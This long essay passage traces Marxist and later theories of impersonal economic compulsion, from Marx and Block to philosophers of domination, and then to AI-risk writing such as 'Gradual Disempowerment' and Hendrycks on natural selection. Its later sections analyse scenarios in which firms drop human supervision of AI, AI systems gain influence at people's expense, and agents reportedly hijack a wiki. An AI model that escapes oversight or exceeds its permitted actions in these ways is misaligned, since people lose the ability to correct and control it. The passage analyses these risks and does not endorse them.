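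Whether full automation would end capital depends partly on whether capital is an independent source of profit. The Earl of Lauderdale thought it was, because machines do work that people would otherwise have to do. Marx attacks this view in the Fragment, arguing that a machine passes on only the value that went into making it, although it can also help an employer get more surplus labour from his workers. He quotes the socialist Thomas Hodgskin, who had written that a road-builder may share the profits with a road-user, but the road itself cannot.

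The first firm to install a better machine makes an extra profit for a while, which can mislead owners. A 2017 book extract from Oxford University Press explains that capitalists infer from this profit that machines create value.

Critics ask why labour should be special. If producing ten barrels of oil uses up six, counting the oil needed to make the equipment, then oil also yields more than it consumes. One could measure every product in oil and call the difference "surplus oil value".

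Ian Wright answers this in Cosmonaut's *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (2021) by appealing to powers that only human beings have. He argues that people, unlike machines in general, can act to change the level of profits in an economy. A reply, Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), objects that Marx never explained value by human creativity and even ridiculed the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power".

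The two positions have different consequences for AI. If labour creates value because people can invent better methods, then AI systems that invent better methods should create value too. If value instead depends on a social relation in which people have to sell their labour, then a machine that someone owns outright creates no more value than a horse does, however clever it is. An economy without human workers would then contain no value in Marx's sense, but this follows largely from the definition and doesn't tell us whether automated firms could keep selling things for more than they cost to make.

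### An inhuman power

*Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) takes seriously the possibility of capital without people. Its title comes from a line Marx wrote in 1844, "finally an inhuman power rules over everything", about workers who had lost control of what they made and how they made it. The book presents AI as the culmination of this process, "the power of autonomous capital".

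Khreiche (2020) reviews how the book's position differs from that of the rest of the left. Some critics treat automation mainly as hype that conceals low-paid human work, while Mason and Bastani expect people to detach the technology from capitalism and use it for themselves. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues think the first group underestimates AI and the second underestimates capital. They expect AI to become infrastructure, like railways or electricity, that every competitive firm has to use.

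Their most speculative chapter is about artificial general intelligence, which would match the full range of human abilities. They draw on animal studies and on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, to question Marx's assumption that some abilities are distinctively human. If machines could fully take over labour, they suggest, humanity might become outdated hardware for capital.

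In a 2019 interview with DigiLabour, Dyer-Witheford admitted that he had once contributed to the optimistic post-operaist view. He warned those who hope AI will free people from capital that the result may instead be that "capital becomes free from the human".

That phrase could describe two different changes. Capital might no longer depend on workers, while people still owned the firms and lived on the profits. It would also be independent of owners only if something else held the property or made investment decisions that the owners could no longer reverse. The first change doesn't automatically lead to the second, because an owner with no workers could still close a factory or spend its profits on himself if competition allowed it.

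### The division of labour inside the machine

In the Fragment's short account of how machines come to exist, employers divide a job into simpler and simpler operations until a mechanism can take the worker's place. Pasquinelli (2023) starts from this account, which he calls the labour theory of automation, and applies it to computing in *The Automation of General Intelligence*, the conclusion to his book *The Eye of the Master*.

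Pasquinelli's best example is the Difference Engine, an early calculating machine. The French mathematician Gaspard de Prony had organised the calculation of logarithm tables by dividing the work among many people, and the English inventor Charles Babbage designed the machine to carry out the same method. Pasquinelli thinks today's large AI models do something similar with text, images and records of behaviour from all over the world, and are the nearest thing yet to a mechanised general intellect. In the 2025 lecture he concludes that "the constitution of AI is the global division of labour".

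Pasquinelli's case is weaker for neural networks than for Babbage's engine. He relies partly on the fact that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network in the 1950s, borrowed statistical methods from psychological testing. This shows where some of the mathematics came from, but not that every later system copies human work. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing against itself, without records of human games.

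Even where Pasquinelli is right about the past, AI systems that contain a great deal of human labour may need little more of it in the future. Similarly, a mill can keep using a power loom long after the last handloom weaver has retired.

### Three outcomes

These writers arrive at three different outcomes of full automation, and each depends on a premise that the others can reject.

| Outcome | What has to be true |
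|---|---|
| Capital ends | Profit depends on human labour, and machines replace nearly all of it |
| Capital continues without people | Machines can create value, or profit doesn't require human labour; firms can also find buyers without wage earners |
| People are still needed somewhere | Some necessary work remains that machines can't do, or that people do more cheaply |

Tugan-Baranovsky's economy with a single worker shows that the buyers in the second row could be other firms, at least arithmetically. Liu expects the third outcome. On his reading, Marx thought high technological unemployment was unlikely under capitalism, because displaced workers form a reserve that employers can find new ways to exploit. The English economist David Ricardo had been more worried, thinking that displaced workers might stay unemployed unless the owners' additional spending created other jobs.

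Liu adds that low wages weaken the incentive to automate. Suppose a machine does a day's work for five shillings and replaces someone who earned six. If the unemployed worker offers to do the job for four, the employer may take him back. But workers can undercut the machine only while it costs more than a person needs to live on. If it costs one shilling a day and food costs two, no worker can survive on a wage low enough to compete.

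The evidence so far can't settle the matter. Liu notes that the American labour force grew by 4 million between the end of 2022 and September 2024, although advertisements for software developers on one large job site fell by 45 per cent between ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and the end of 2023. These figures cover less than two years, and a labour force includes people looking for work, so its growth doesn't necessarily mean that more people had jobs. Liu also points to the low-paid workers in developing countries who help to train AI models. Kirk, writing for the geography journal *Antipode*, accepts that AI depends on such work today but imagines systems that could do this work themselves. He thinks the result could be socialist redistribution or extreme inequality, with a large population that the economy no longer needs.

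The first outcome is therefore less reassuring than Mason and Bastani suggest. Owners whose machines could supply everything they wanted would have no reason to hire anyone or sell anything. Capital in Marx's sense would no longer exist, but everyone else could still be without the machines.

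## Domination without a dominator, and whether compulsion excuses the powerful, 1969–2024

People no longer hired by the owners of such machines would depend on the state for a living, so it would matter whether a state can act against owners. Ralph Miliband's book *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969) began a long dispute among Marxists about this. Miliband, who taught politics in London, showed that ministers, judges and senior officials mostly came from the same backgrounds as business owners and had personal ties with them.

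Poulantzas, a Greek theorist in Paris, replied in *The Problem of the Capitalist State*. He accepted the evidence but thought Miliband had mistaken an effect for a cause. He held that the role of the state and the interests of the ruling class coincide "by reason of the system itself", whoever holds office. He even thought that a state serves capitalists best when they don't run it, because it can then overrule some of them for the good of the rest.

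Miliband, in *The Capitalist State*, called this "structural super-determinism". He argued that if structures determined everything, it would make no difference whether democrats or fascists governed, and that the Communist International had made the mistake of believing this about the Nazis. The two men disagreed less about business. Miliband himself described the modern manager as "both master and servant" of the system, because a manager must make profits whatever else he wants.

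Six years later, in *The Capitalist State*, Poulantzas admitted that he had too often used history only to illustrate his theory, though he denied being a structuralist. But he had not explained what would happen to a government of former miners that tried to act against business, which left his theory open to Elster's complaint about missing mechanisms.

### A veto without a vote

The American sociologist Fred Block argued in a 1977 essay, which Jacobin reprinted in 2020 as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, that capitalists know what is good for their own firms but seldom what would keep capitalism as a whole going. The people who run the government, whom he calls state managers, have to think about the whole economy, whatever their politics, because in a slump they collect less tax, find it harder to borrow, and are blamed by voters for unemployment.

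The risk of a slump depends largely on how much private owners invest. An owner considering a new factory looks at wages and likely sales, but also at whether taxes will rise, workers are restless or the government will interfere. Block calls the sum of these judgements business confidence. When it falls, investment falls, and the government is in trouble even if no owner meant to punish it. Owners therefore have a veto over policy, and they can use it without meeting or agreeing on anything.

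Block describes what usually follows when a left-wing government takes office and attempts large reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Firms raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, money leaves the country and foreign banks stop lending. The government can give up its programme, or it can control prices, imports and the movement of money. But controls frighten owners who had been calm, so they invest less, jobs disappear and shops run short of goods. The government could take over the idle firms, but it has promised its voters gradual change and has little support for anything more drastic. It then loses office, sometimes in a military coup.

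Block based this sequence partly on Chile, where the army overthrew the socialist president Salvador Allende in 1973. He argued that conspiracies against such governments are "basically superfluous". Chile is a poor test of that claim because the Nixon administration did conspire against Allende, restricting credit to Chile and secretly funding his opponents.

France is a better example of capital constraining a government, because no foreign power had to arrange it. François Mitterrand's government, elected in 1981, raised the minimum wage and pensions and nationalised most of the banks. Money left the country, the government devalued the franc three times in about eighteen months, and in March 1983 it turned to austerity. But some of Mitterrand's advisers wanted to leave the European exchange-rate system and continue the original programme, so he had an alternative, though perhaps a bad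 one. France was also expanding while its trading partners were in recession, which would have caused a trade deficit even if business had been confident.

Block argues that governments could grow so much in the twentieth century, despite the owners' veto, because the veto weakens in wars, deep depressions and periods of reconstruction. In a depression, owners are hardly investing, so they have little left to withhold. Workers press for reforms, and state managers grant some of them because a larger state gives the managers more power. When business recovers its veto, state managers tend to keep the reforms that help investment and drop others. This selection mechanism can explain why reforms useful to capital last even if nobody passed them for that purpose.

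In his epilogue for Jacobin, Block says Franklin Roosevelt could appoint his friend Henry Morgenthau to the Treasury instead of a financier, and leave the gold standard, because capital had no safer country to go to. Block has the order wrong, since Roosevelt left gold in April 1933 under his first Treasury secretary, the industrialist William Woodin, and Morgenthau took over around the end of that year. So Roosevelt did begin with a reassuring businessman, but his reforms still went much further than most owners wanted.

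The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion without Marxism in "The Market as Prison" (1982). *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly 2007) explains that for Lindblom the market works by inducement. A government can order people to pay a tax, but it cannot order them to invest or hire, so it has to offer them incentives. If it doubled the minimum wage overnight, unemployment would follow as a punishment that nobody had to impose. Lindblom noted that democracy has arisen only in countries with markets, but he thought that markets prevent any country from becoming fully democratic.

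The market punishes governments less automatically than Lindblom's word "prison" suggests. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, studied fast-food restaurants after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and neighbouring Pennsylvania did not. They found no loss of jobs. The rise was only 19 per cent, so this doesn't refute Lindblom, but it shows that governments, too, can have room to act without being punished, and may not know how much until they try.

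### Who dominates the factory owner?

Block and Lindblom describe compulsion that no one intends. Philosophers disagree about whether to call it domination, and one case illustrates most of their differences.

Suppose a shoe factory pays 50 workers £500 a week each, or £25,000 in all. After paying for everything except wages, it has £27,000 a week, so the owner makes £2,000. A rival then lowers its prices. The owner has to lower his too, and the £27,000 shrinks to £23,000. He loses £2,000 a week. If he has no reserves and can save nothing elsewhere, he must either cut wages to £460 or close the factory.

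In *Republicanism* (1997), the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit revived an old idea of freedom as not living under a master. A slave whose owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any time. Pettit defines domination as subjection to arbitrary power, meaning power that its holder does not have to use in the interests of those under it. Frank Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), sets three conditions for domination: one party depends on the relationship, the other has more power, and no effective rules control how the stronger party uses that power.

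On either definition, the shoe workers are dominated if they would find it hard to leave and neither the law nor a union restrains their employer. The owner is not dominated, because the rival cannot give him orders and the customers are only choosing shoes. But if one large retailer buys his whole output and can dictate the price, the retailer may dominate him, even though he still loses £2,000 a week. Pettit and Lovett can therefore distinguish domination by a particular person or firm from ordinary market pressure, which helps in deciding whom to restrain.

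Their approach has an odd consequence, however. In *Exit Left* (2017), the political theorist Robert Taylor argues that competition protects people from domination, because workers who can easily move to another employer need not fear their current one. If competition were perfect, the shoe factory's owner could not pay less than the going wage without losing his staff, or pay more without going out of business. He would have hardly any arbitrary power over wages, yet the workers' pay would still drop by £40.

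William Clare Roberts, a political theorist, thinks something dominates both sides in such a case. His *Marx's Inferno* (2017) argues that Marx extended the republican idea of domination from masters to markets. In the Truthout interview *Dismantling Domination*, Roberts defines being dominated as being "subject to the whims or caprice of others". The others need not be one person. The owner's income depends on what thousands of strangers will pay and what his rivals charge, and none of them has to consider him. Bruno Leipold's *Citizen Marx* makes a similar argument. According to Spectre's review, *Marx’s Republican Communism*, Leipold traces the market's domination of everyone to competition among capitals as well as among workers. The reviewer would start from the theory of value instead.

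If being subject to other people's whims is enough for domination, though, a singer whom audiences tire of is also dominated, and the word begins to cover every disappointment that depends on other people. The account also puts the owner and his workers in the same position. Burgis makes a related criticism of Roberts's *Marx's Inferno*, arguing that for Marx, market dynamics produce capitalism only when combined with a propertyless workforce.

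The philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, whose prison comparison appeared on Justice Everywhere, denies that structures dominate anyone. He thinks domination always requires a dominator and someone dominated, and becomes structural when a third element, which he calls a regulator, upholds the relation between them. Under capitalism the main regulator is the state, which enforces property and contracts. The shoe workers can cook, sew or build for a living only if someone can profit from it. A kind employer doesn't change this, because they still need his permission to work.

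Vrousalis imagines a prison with 990 prisoners and ten guards. A few prisoners use loopholes to become guards, but the share of guards stays at about 1 per cent without anyone planning it. Each guard keeps order for his own benefit and may expect the others to neglect their duties. As a group, the guards have power over the prisoners, though they never act together. They also face constraints, but Vrousalis insists that being constrained to dominate others does not make a guard unfree in his role as guard.

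| | Who dominates the workers? | Who dominates the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Pettit and Lovett | The owner, unless rules control his power | No one, unless a single buyer can dictate to him |
| Roberts | The market, partly through the owner | The market |
| Vrousalis | Capitalists, with the state's support | No one |

Now suppose the 50 workers buy the factory with their savings. They still have £23,000 a week to share, so they still get £460 each. Roberts can explain this easily, since the same market rules the new owners. For Pettit and Lovett, the workers have escaped a master but still face a hard constraint. Vrousalis's answer depends on how the workers paid, because he thinks capital can also control people's work through credit. If a bank had lent them the money, the bank might now have that control.

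All of these philosophers could predict the £460. They disagree about whether the original owner may call himself a fellow victim, and Vrousalis has the better argument. Competition fixed the size of the wage bill, but the owner still decided whom to keep and who worked on Saturdays. But Roberts is right that removing the owner would not remove the pressure.

An explanation of the pressure must still include people. *Structural domination in the labor market* accepts that societies can produce domination unintentionally, but warns that an account without agency might fail to explain how domination persists. *Domination and Agency in Capitalism* makes a similar point about Mau's work, valuing its account of capital's anonymous constraints but arguing that it should be combined with an account of actors. In the shoe trade, those actors include the rival who lowered his prices and any lender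 who would refuse the owner more time.

### "Maybe there's nobody to shoot"

In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx wrote that he treats capitalists only as personifications of economic categories, and that his standpoint can less than any other make the individual responsible for relations "whose creature he socially remains". He excused individuals only for the relations themselves, since no mill owner invented wage labour or could have abolished it. He did not excuse what owners do within those relations, and he plainly blamed the silk manufacturers who lied to Parliament.

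In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tractor driver comes to plough up a tenant farmer's land and knock down his house. The tenant threatens to shoot him. The driver answers that he earns three dollars a day and has children to feed, and that another man would be on the tractor before the tenant was hanged. He says his orders come from a bank, which has orders from the East to make the land profitable or be closed down, and that there may be nobody to shoot.

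The driver has given two separate excuses. One is compulsion, because refusing would cost him his living. The other is that refusing would not save the house. Either can be true without the other. A rich man's son who drove the tractor for fun might be just as easy to replace, so his refusing would not save the house either. A driver with rare skills might save the house by refusing but lose his living.

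The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the second excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He first distinguished making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, a hundred bandits rob a hundred villagers, who each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each has plainly stolen someone's lunch. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager can notice what any one bandit has done, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the harm, even when his effect on each villager is too small to notice. An employer whose lower wages reduce pay across a whole industry by a fraction of a penny is in the same position as the bandits who take one bean from each bowl.

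The excuse that someone else would do it is harder to answer when a replacement really would take the same beans. Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences, so he took the excuse seriously, but he thought people often forget the side effects of refusing, such as encouraging others. They also tend to treat a likely replacement as a certain one. If the bank means to evict 20 families and has a 90 per cent chance of finding another driver, refusing still saves two families on average.

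The excuse is also circular. Suppose ten men in the county can drive a tractor. Each says that the other nine would do it, and each is right only because the others reason as he does. If all ten refused, the families would stay, at least until the bank found another driver. The argument would also excuse a hired killer whose employer had someone else ready to do the job, and hardly anyone would accept that. If someone else would have done it, refusing might have achieved little, but that does not show that doing it was permissible.

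Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes took the title of their debate *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008) from Steinbeck's scene. Lukes ties power to responsibility, so he looks for the powerful among people who could have acted differently and can be held to account. Hayward objects that this search may find no one, while the tenants remain unfree because of arrangements that people made and could change. She would rather ask which arrangements limit people's freedom, whoever is to blame. Her question suits someone drafting a law, but Lukes's gives a reason to keep tracing the bank's orders back east, because somebody there decided what return the land had to earn and may have been able to accept less.

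### Responsibility without blame

Iris Marion Young tried to preserve responsibility for injustice while dropping most of the blame. In her work on sweatshops and in the posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she distinguished liability, which falls on those who caused a past harm and must answer for it, from political responsibility, which is forward-looking and shared by everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process. This includes shoppers who have done nothing wrong by ordinary standards. People discharge this responsibility by joining with others to change the process.

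For Young, how much someone has to do depends on how much power they have over the process, how much they benefit from it, what interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can already act together. In the shoe trade, a big retailer would have to do more than a small manufacturer because it has more power over prices. Buyers benefit from cheap shoes, the workers have the strongest interest in change, and a trade association could bring the owners together to ask for a minimum wage.

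Young also listed ways people avoid this responsibility, one of which is to treat social processes as if they were forces of nature. An owner who says that "the market" cut his workers' wages does this, even if he could not have paid them more, because he leaves out the possibility of changing the rules.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, doubted that blame can be left out. If someone ignores a responsibility to act this year, next year they are at fault for having ignored it. It would be strange to keep telling them about their future responsibilities without ever mentioning what they had failed to do. Young feared that blame makes people defensive and divides those who need to work together. That may be a good reason not to voice blame, but it doesn't show that no one deserves it.

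Maeve McKeown's objection in *With Power Comes Responsibility* (2024) concerns the powerful. She distinguishes injustice that no one could readily prevent, injustice that powerful agents could end but don't, and injustice that they deliberately maintain because they profit from it. Young's approach suits the first kind, but McKeown thinks critics should hold powerful agents morally responsible for the other two. To apply this distinction, critics have to know which kind of injustice they are looking at, and the powerful have an obvious reason to claim that it is the first.

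### Testing a claim of compulsion

The shoe factory's owner says that he had to cut wages. An outsider could begin by asking what would have happened to him if he had refused, and "the factory would have closed" is an incomplete answer. If he had cut wages to £480 instead of £460, he would have lost £1,000 a week, compared with £2,000 if he hadn't cut them at all. If he had closed the factory, he might have sold the machines and lived on the money while his workers looked for jobs.

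The threatened loss must also bear some proportion to the harm being excused. English criminal law accepts threats of death or serious injury as an excuse for many crimes, but not the threat of financial ruin. In 1987 the House of Lords confirmed that even a threat of death does not excuse murder. The threat of losing a factory is serious and might excuse a wage cut of 8 per cent, but it would not excuse locking the fire exits to stop workers from taking breaks.

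How long the owner could have kept paying the old wages depends on his financial slack. With £52,000 in the bank, he could have paid them for 26 weeks, and the rival might have raised its prices by then. Studies of takeover laws suggest that managers in sheltered industries have more slack than those in competitive ones, but outsiders need the owner's accounts to check how much he had. They also need accounts from earlier years to see whether he reduced it himself. If he paid himself a special dividend of £104,000 shortly before the price cut, he took out enough to pay the old wages for another year. He may then be telling the truth when he says he has no slack now, but he is partly responsible for that.

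How the owner responds to rules that apply to every firm is also evidence. Like the mill owners who fought the factory laws, he is harder to believe if he lobbies against a minimum wage of £500 for every shoe factory, unless foreign rivals would escape it. His support for such a law would be weaker evidence if the law hurt his smaller rivals more than him, and the same doubt applies to the potters of 1863. Support is the strongest evidence when the owner loses something by it and continues it after the publicity has ended.

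Finally, it matters whether he helped to start the race. If the rival cut its prices only because he had cut his own the year before to win its customers, he is caught in a price war that he began. Similarly, in English courts, someone who freely joins a violent gang generally cannot plead in his defence that the gang later threatened him into a robbery.

American judges at Nuremberg considered both of these questions, how willing the defendants were and what they risked by refusing, when they tried German industrialists for using forced labour. The defendants said that the Nazi state had set their production quotas and assigned the labourers, and that it would have punished any refusal. In the trial of Friedrich Flick and five colleagues in 1947, the tribunal accepted this defence for four of the men. It convicted Flick and his deputy Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval,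 had sought a larger quota of railway wagons, and prisoners to build them. The following year another tribunal rejected the same defence from Alfried Krupp and his directors. It found that they had participated willingly, and that by refusing they would have risked at most Krupp's control of his plant and the directors' jobs, which could not justify what they had done to the labourers.

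## How theories of AI risk took up the idea of competition that rules everyone, 2014–2026

Since 2014, several writers on AI risk have described a compulsion that no one orders, whereas the industrialists tried at Nuremberg said their government had compelled them. Most of these writers came to the idea through economics, game theory or biology rather than through Marx.

### From Moloch to natural selection

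The best-known early version is *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander. Moloch is a demon in a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and Alexander used the name for situations in which competition makes everyone give up something they all value. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each could earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If they all run filters, which cost $300 a month per farm, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, and the others earn $699 each.

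That farmer is tempted but not compelled, and the others can still make a living. But once the other 999 have switched off their filters, a farmer who keeps his running loses $299 a month. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and agreements had held back many such races, and that technology would weaken some of these restraints. He hoped for a superintelligent AI that shared human values and was strong enough to end the competition. Most later writers have thought that AI is more likely to intensify it.

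The political scientist Allan Dafoe made a related argument in an academic paper, *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians who study one invention closely usually find people making choices about it. Dafoe argued that economic and military competition narrows those choices, so that technology follows a fairly predictable path over long periods and large areas. Japan is a plausible example. Its rulers could neglect new weapons for two centuries while they kept most foreigners out, but within a few decades after American warships arrived in 1853, they were building a modern army and the industry to supply it.

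In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described processes that lead to much the same result no matter who takes part. In his main story, companies automate their management one after another because automated companies negotiate and build faster. These companies trade more and more with each other, until their board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve them. Replacing one board or one AI system changes little, because another company takes over the business. Marx had made a similar claim about a generous man who inherits a mill with no profit to spare.

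Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, compared competition among AI systems to evolution in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in success, and AI systems have all three because developers make many versions, build on those that do well and drop the rest. Hendrycks expected this to favour systems that gain influence at people's expense. Selection also needs a population, and there could be millions of AI systems, whereas there is only one world economy. The argument's weakness is that people still do most of the selecting. AI buyers may prefer obedient systems, just as farmers have bred cattle for docility for thousands of years. The risk Hendrycks described therefore depends largely on whether people keep doing the selecting.

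### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever disobeyed an instruction or colluded with another.

1. Economies, governments and other large systems serve people's interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
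3. If the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift in the same direction, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and might not survive.

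An unpopular war shows the difference between explicit and implicit influence. Voters can remove the government, which is an explicit check. The government also needs soldiers who will fight, as Russia's government did in 1917, and that is an implicit check. An army of machines would remove the implicit check even if elections continued, and a government with less to fear from its people might then take less notice of the elections.

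Competition drives the change. Kulveit and colleagues expect that managers, officials and investors will come under pressure to involve people less, and that those who resist will lose their place to those who don't. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a long defence of the thesis, adds a premise he thinks the argument needs, which is that owners will increasingly let AI systems act without supervision because this is more efficient, and that owners who insist on control will lose to owners who give it up.

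Suppose a haulage firm takes in £500,000 a month and spends £490,000, including £20,000 on staff who check the contracts its AI system makes. A rival dismisses its own checkers and cuts its prices by 3 per cent. If the firm matches the cut, it takes in £485,000. It then loses £5,000 a month if it keeps the checkers and makes £15,000 if it dismisses them.

This assumes that the checkers catch little that would cost the firm money. If unchecked mistakes cost the rival more than £20,000 a month, the rival has saved nothing, and competition will favour supervision. So the checks most at risk are those that mainly protect other people, such as drivers or other road users. Mowshowitz's premise is likely to hold where AI systems reliably make money for a firm, whether or not they are safe for everyone else.

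In culture, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-made stories, arguments and companions to win people's attention, partly by exploiting human weaknesses. In government, they expect AI to take over administration and security until the state runs well with little participation by its citizens. These changes could reinforce one another. Companies can spend some of their profits from automation on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which brings laws that allow more automation and so more profit. A state that uses AI to influence people's beliefs can make it harder for them to organise against these changes.

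But a self-reinforcing loop can level off. If people lose 10 points of influence and each loss causes a further loss half as large, the total loss approaches 20 points. It grows without limit only if each loss is at least as large as the one before. Kulveit and colleagues describe the direction of these effects but don't measure their strength, so the fifth claim does not by itself establish the sixth.

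"Gradual Disempowerment" suggests a progressive tax on AI revenue, laws that require human oversight of important decisions, and social norms against AI that is too independent, but it admits that no one has a convincing plan. Mowshowitz doubts that such laws would work, because a human overseer who slows down a faster AI system is likely to lose the job, and an AI system barred from owning property could find a person to hold the property on paper.

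### Beside Marx, Weber and Postone

The table sets the thesis beside the three older theories. The entries on slack are partly guesswork, since none of these writers measured it.

| | Who is compelled | By what mechanism | How much slack | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marx | Owners and workers | Cheaper rivals ruin owners who don't keep up; workers need wages | Little for small firms, more for rich ones | Producers own the workshops in common |
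| Weber | Everyone in a large organisation, including its head | Trained officials outperform amateurs and become indispensable | Some, while government and business check each other | He expected no end, only limits |
| Postone | Everyone who depends on labour or capital | Rising productivity keeps raising the standard for an hour's work | Not specified | People stop organising production around labour time |
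| Kulveit and colleagues: economy | Firms and investors | Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't | Less as AI improves | Taxes and limits that apply to all rivals |
| Kulveit and colleagues: state | Governments | AI officials are more efficient; rival states use them | More, since states rarely fail | Stronger democratic control |
| Kulveit and colleagues: culture | People who make media, and their audiences | AI-made work wins attention | Probably a good deal, since people can choose | Norms that favour human influence |

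The economic part is closest to Marx, but the owner of the haulage firm hands over some decisions, while Marx's manufacturer, after installing a better machine, still decided when to run it and what to do with the profit. Marx's machines could weaken a worker's control over production without weakening the owner's.

Weber's account of the minister who depends on officials with knowledge of the files fits the political part better than anything in Marx. AI officials could be even harder to overrule if nobody else understood the files. But human officials have careers, friends and consciences, and they can refuse an order together. A government might also find AI officials easier to replace if several companies offered them. So it is unclear whether AI makes the people at the top more or less dependent on their staff. Weber's steel shell also resembles the cultural part, because people may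 come to like the arrangement that limits them.

Postone's theory fits least well, despite the similar language. If AI replaced human labour, the compulsion he described would fade, while the one Kulveit and colleagues describe would grow stronger.

The mechanism is also clearer in business than among states or in culture. A haulier who refuses to delegate runs out of money, which would satisfy Elster's demand for a mechanism. States seldom eliminate one another, and competition in culture eliminates songs and videos rather than their audiences.

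### Fear of AI as fear of capital

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer draw a different conclusion from the same comparison in *Why We Fear AI* (2025). They agree that the people in charge are not free, because investors or rivals would soon replace anyone who stopped pursuing profit. They write that an oil well as a piece of technology can pump oil, but "the oil well as capital must do so".

Blix and Glimmer take from the cultural critic Mark Fisher the idea that people find it nearly impossible to imagine a system with no one in charge. People also find it hard to read fluent text without imagining an author who meant it. Blix and Glimmer suspect that when a chatbot produces text, people combine these two tendencies and imagine a machine that wants what capital "wants". Their main example is the thought experiment about a superintelligent AI that turns the whole Earth into paper clips. They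 read it as a fable about companies that can never have enough profit, with the blame moved from the companies to the machine.

This may well explain why the paper-clip story appeals to people. But a fear that grows out of experience with companies can still be correct about machines. If Blix and Glimmer are right that profit-seeking drives technology regardless of what executives want, that is also a reason to expect companies to deploy AI they can't control.

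The two views lead to different predictions about organisations that don't seek profit. If capital is the whole problem, an army, a tax office or a workers' cooperative should be able to use very capable AI and remain in charge of it. Kulveit and colleagues would expect people to lose control there too, wherever AI does the work better and people stop checking it. The disagreement resembles the one between Marx and Weber over state-owned mines and armies, and evidence from public agencies would help to settle it.

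Another difference concerns harm that brings the owner no profit. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki in the spring of 2026, and it is hard to see what OpenAI gained from that. Blix and Glimmer could answer that competition encourages companies to build agents before they can control them, which may be true. But the agents' behaviour would then be a separate problem that a change of owner would not automatically solve.

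### Could informed owners redirect their AI?

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked why owners who could see what was happening would let it continue. The reader assumed that AI systems would rarely get away with serious lies, that they would not get strong property rights until people had good reason to trust them, and that there would be no major war. On these assumptions, owners would know what their AI was doing and could change its instructions. The reader expected a few people to gain far too much power, but did not see how everyone would lose it.

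One of the paper's authors answered that investors already have little idea what the companies they own are doing, and that a company can do great harm through ruthless methods without lying. A chief executive who notices such harm can close a department, but that does not stop the harm if every competitor is doing the same thing to survive.

The reader replied that shareholders today know little about their companies but still receive the profits, and asked what would take the money away from them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the same objection. People would lose their wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. Mowshowitz, responding to a similar point from the economist Tyler Cowen, says many AI systems will have no owner in control because people will choose to set them free.

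The critics have the stronger argument. The haulage example explains why an owner stops supervising, but not why he stops collecting the profit. An owner who spends much of the profit may end up like the easygoing spinners, with a shrinking share of the total but more money than before. He would lose his income only if firms that paid dividends could not survive competition from firms that reinvested everything, or if somebody stopped respecting his property. Neither is impossible, but each needs its own argument.

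Others in the discussion argued that an AI system that truly served its user would warn of the danger and help people agree on a remedy. The reply was that people have conflicting wishes. Someone may want to keep control in the long run but not want to think about it today, and an AI system that respects the second wish can be perfectly obedient without fulfilling the first.

### Where is the resistance?

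In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. The paper examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, but not feedback that slows the process. In both, people appear mainly as onlookers, although new technology has often led people to organise.

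Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–12, and the farm workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička imagines two opposing blocs, people whose living depends on AI companies and people who have lost jobs or independence to AI. He also expects countries to move at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ. The expectation of advanced AI might even change society enough to redirect or stop AI's development. He calls this a social singularity, and in that case predicting disempowerment could help to prevent it.

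Jedlička is right that the thesis needs an account of resistance, and *Gradual Disempowerment* says little about it except that AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and the campaign for the Ten Hours Act would have been a better example because it changed the law for every mill. But the factory workers, like the screenwriters, could threaten to withhold work that employers needed. National differences also help less than he suggests if companies can move to the countries with the weakest rules, as Young found with sweatshops.

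He argues mainly against treating the disempowerment that the gradual scenarios describe as the natural continuation of present trends. He does not claim that resistance would win, and he writes that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

### AI systems in competition

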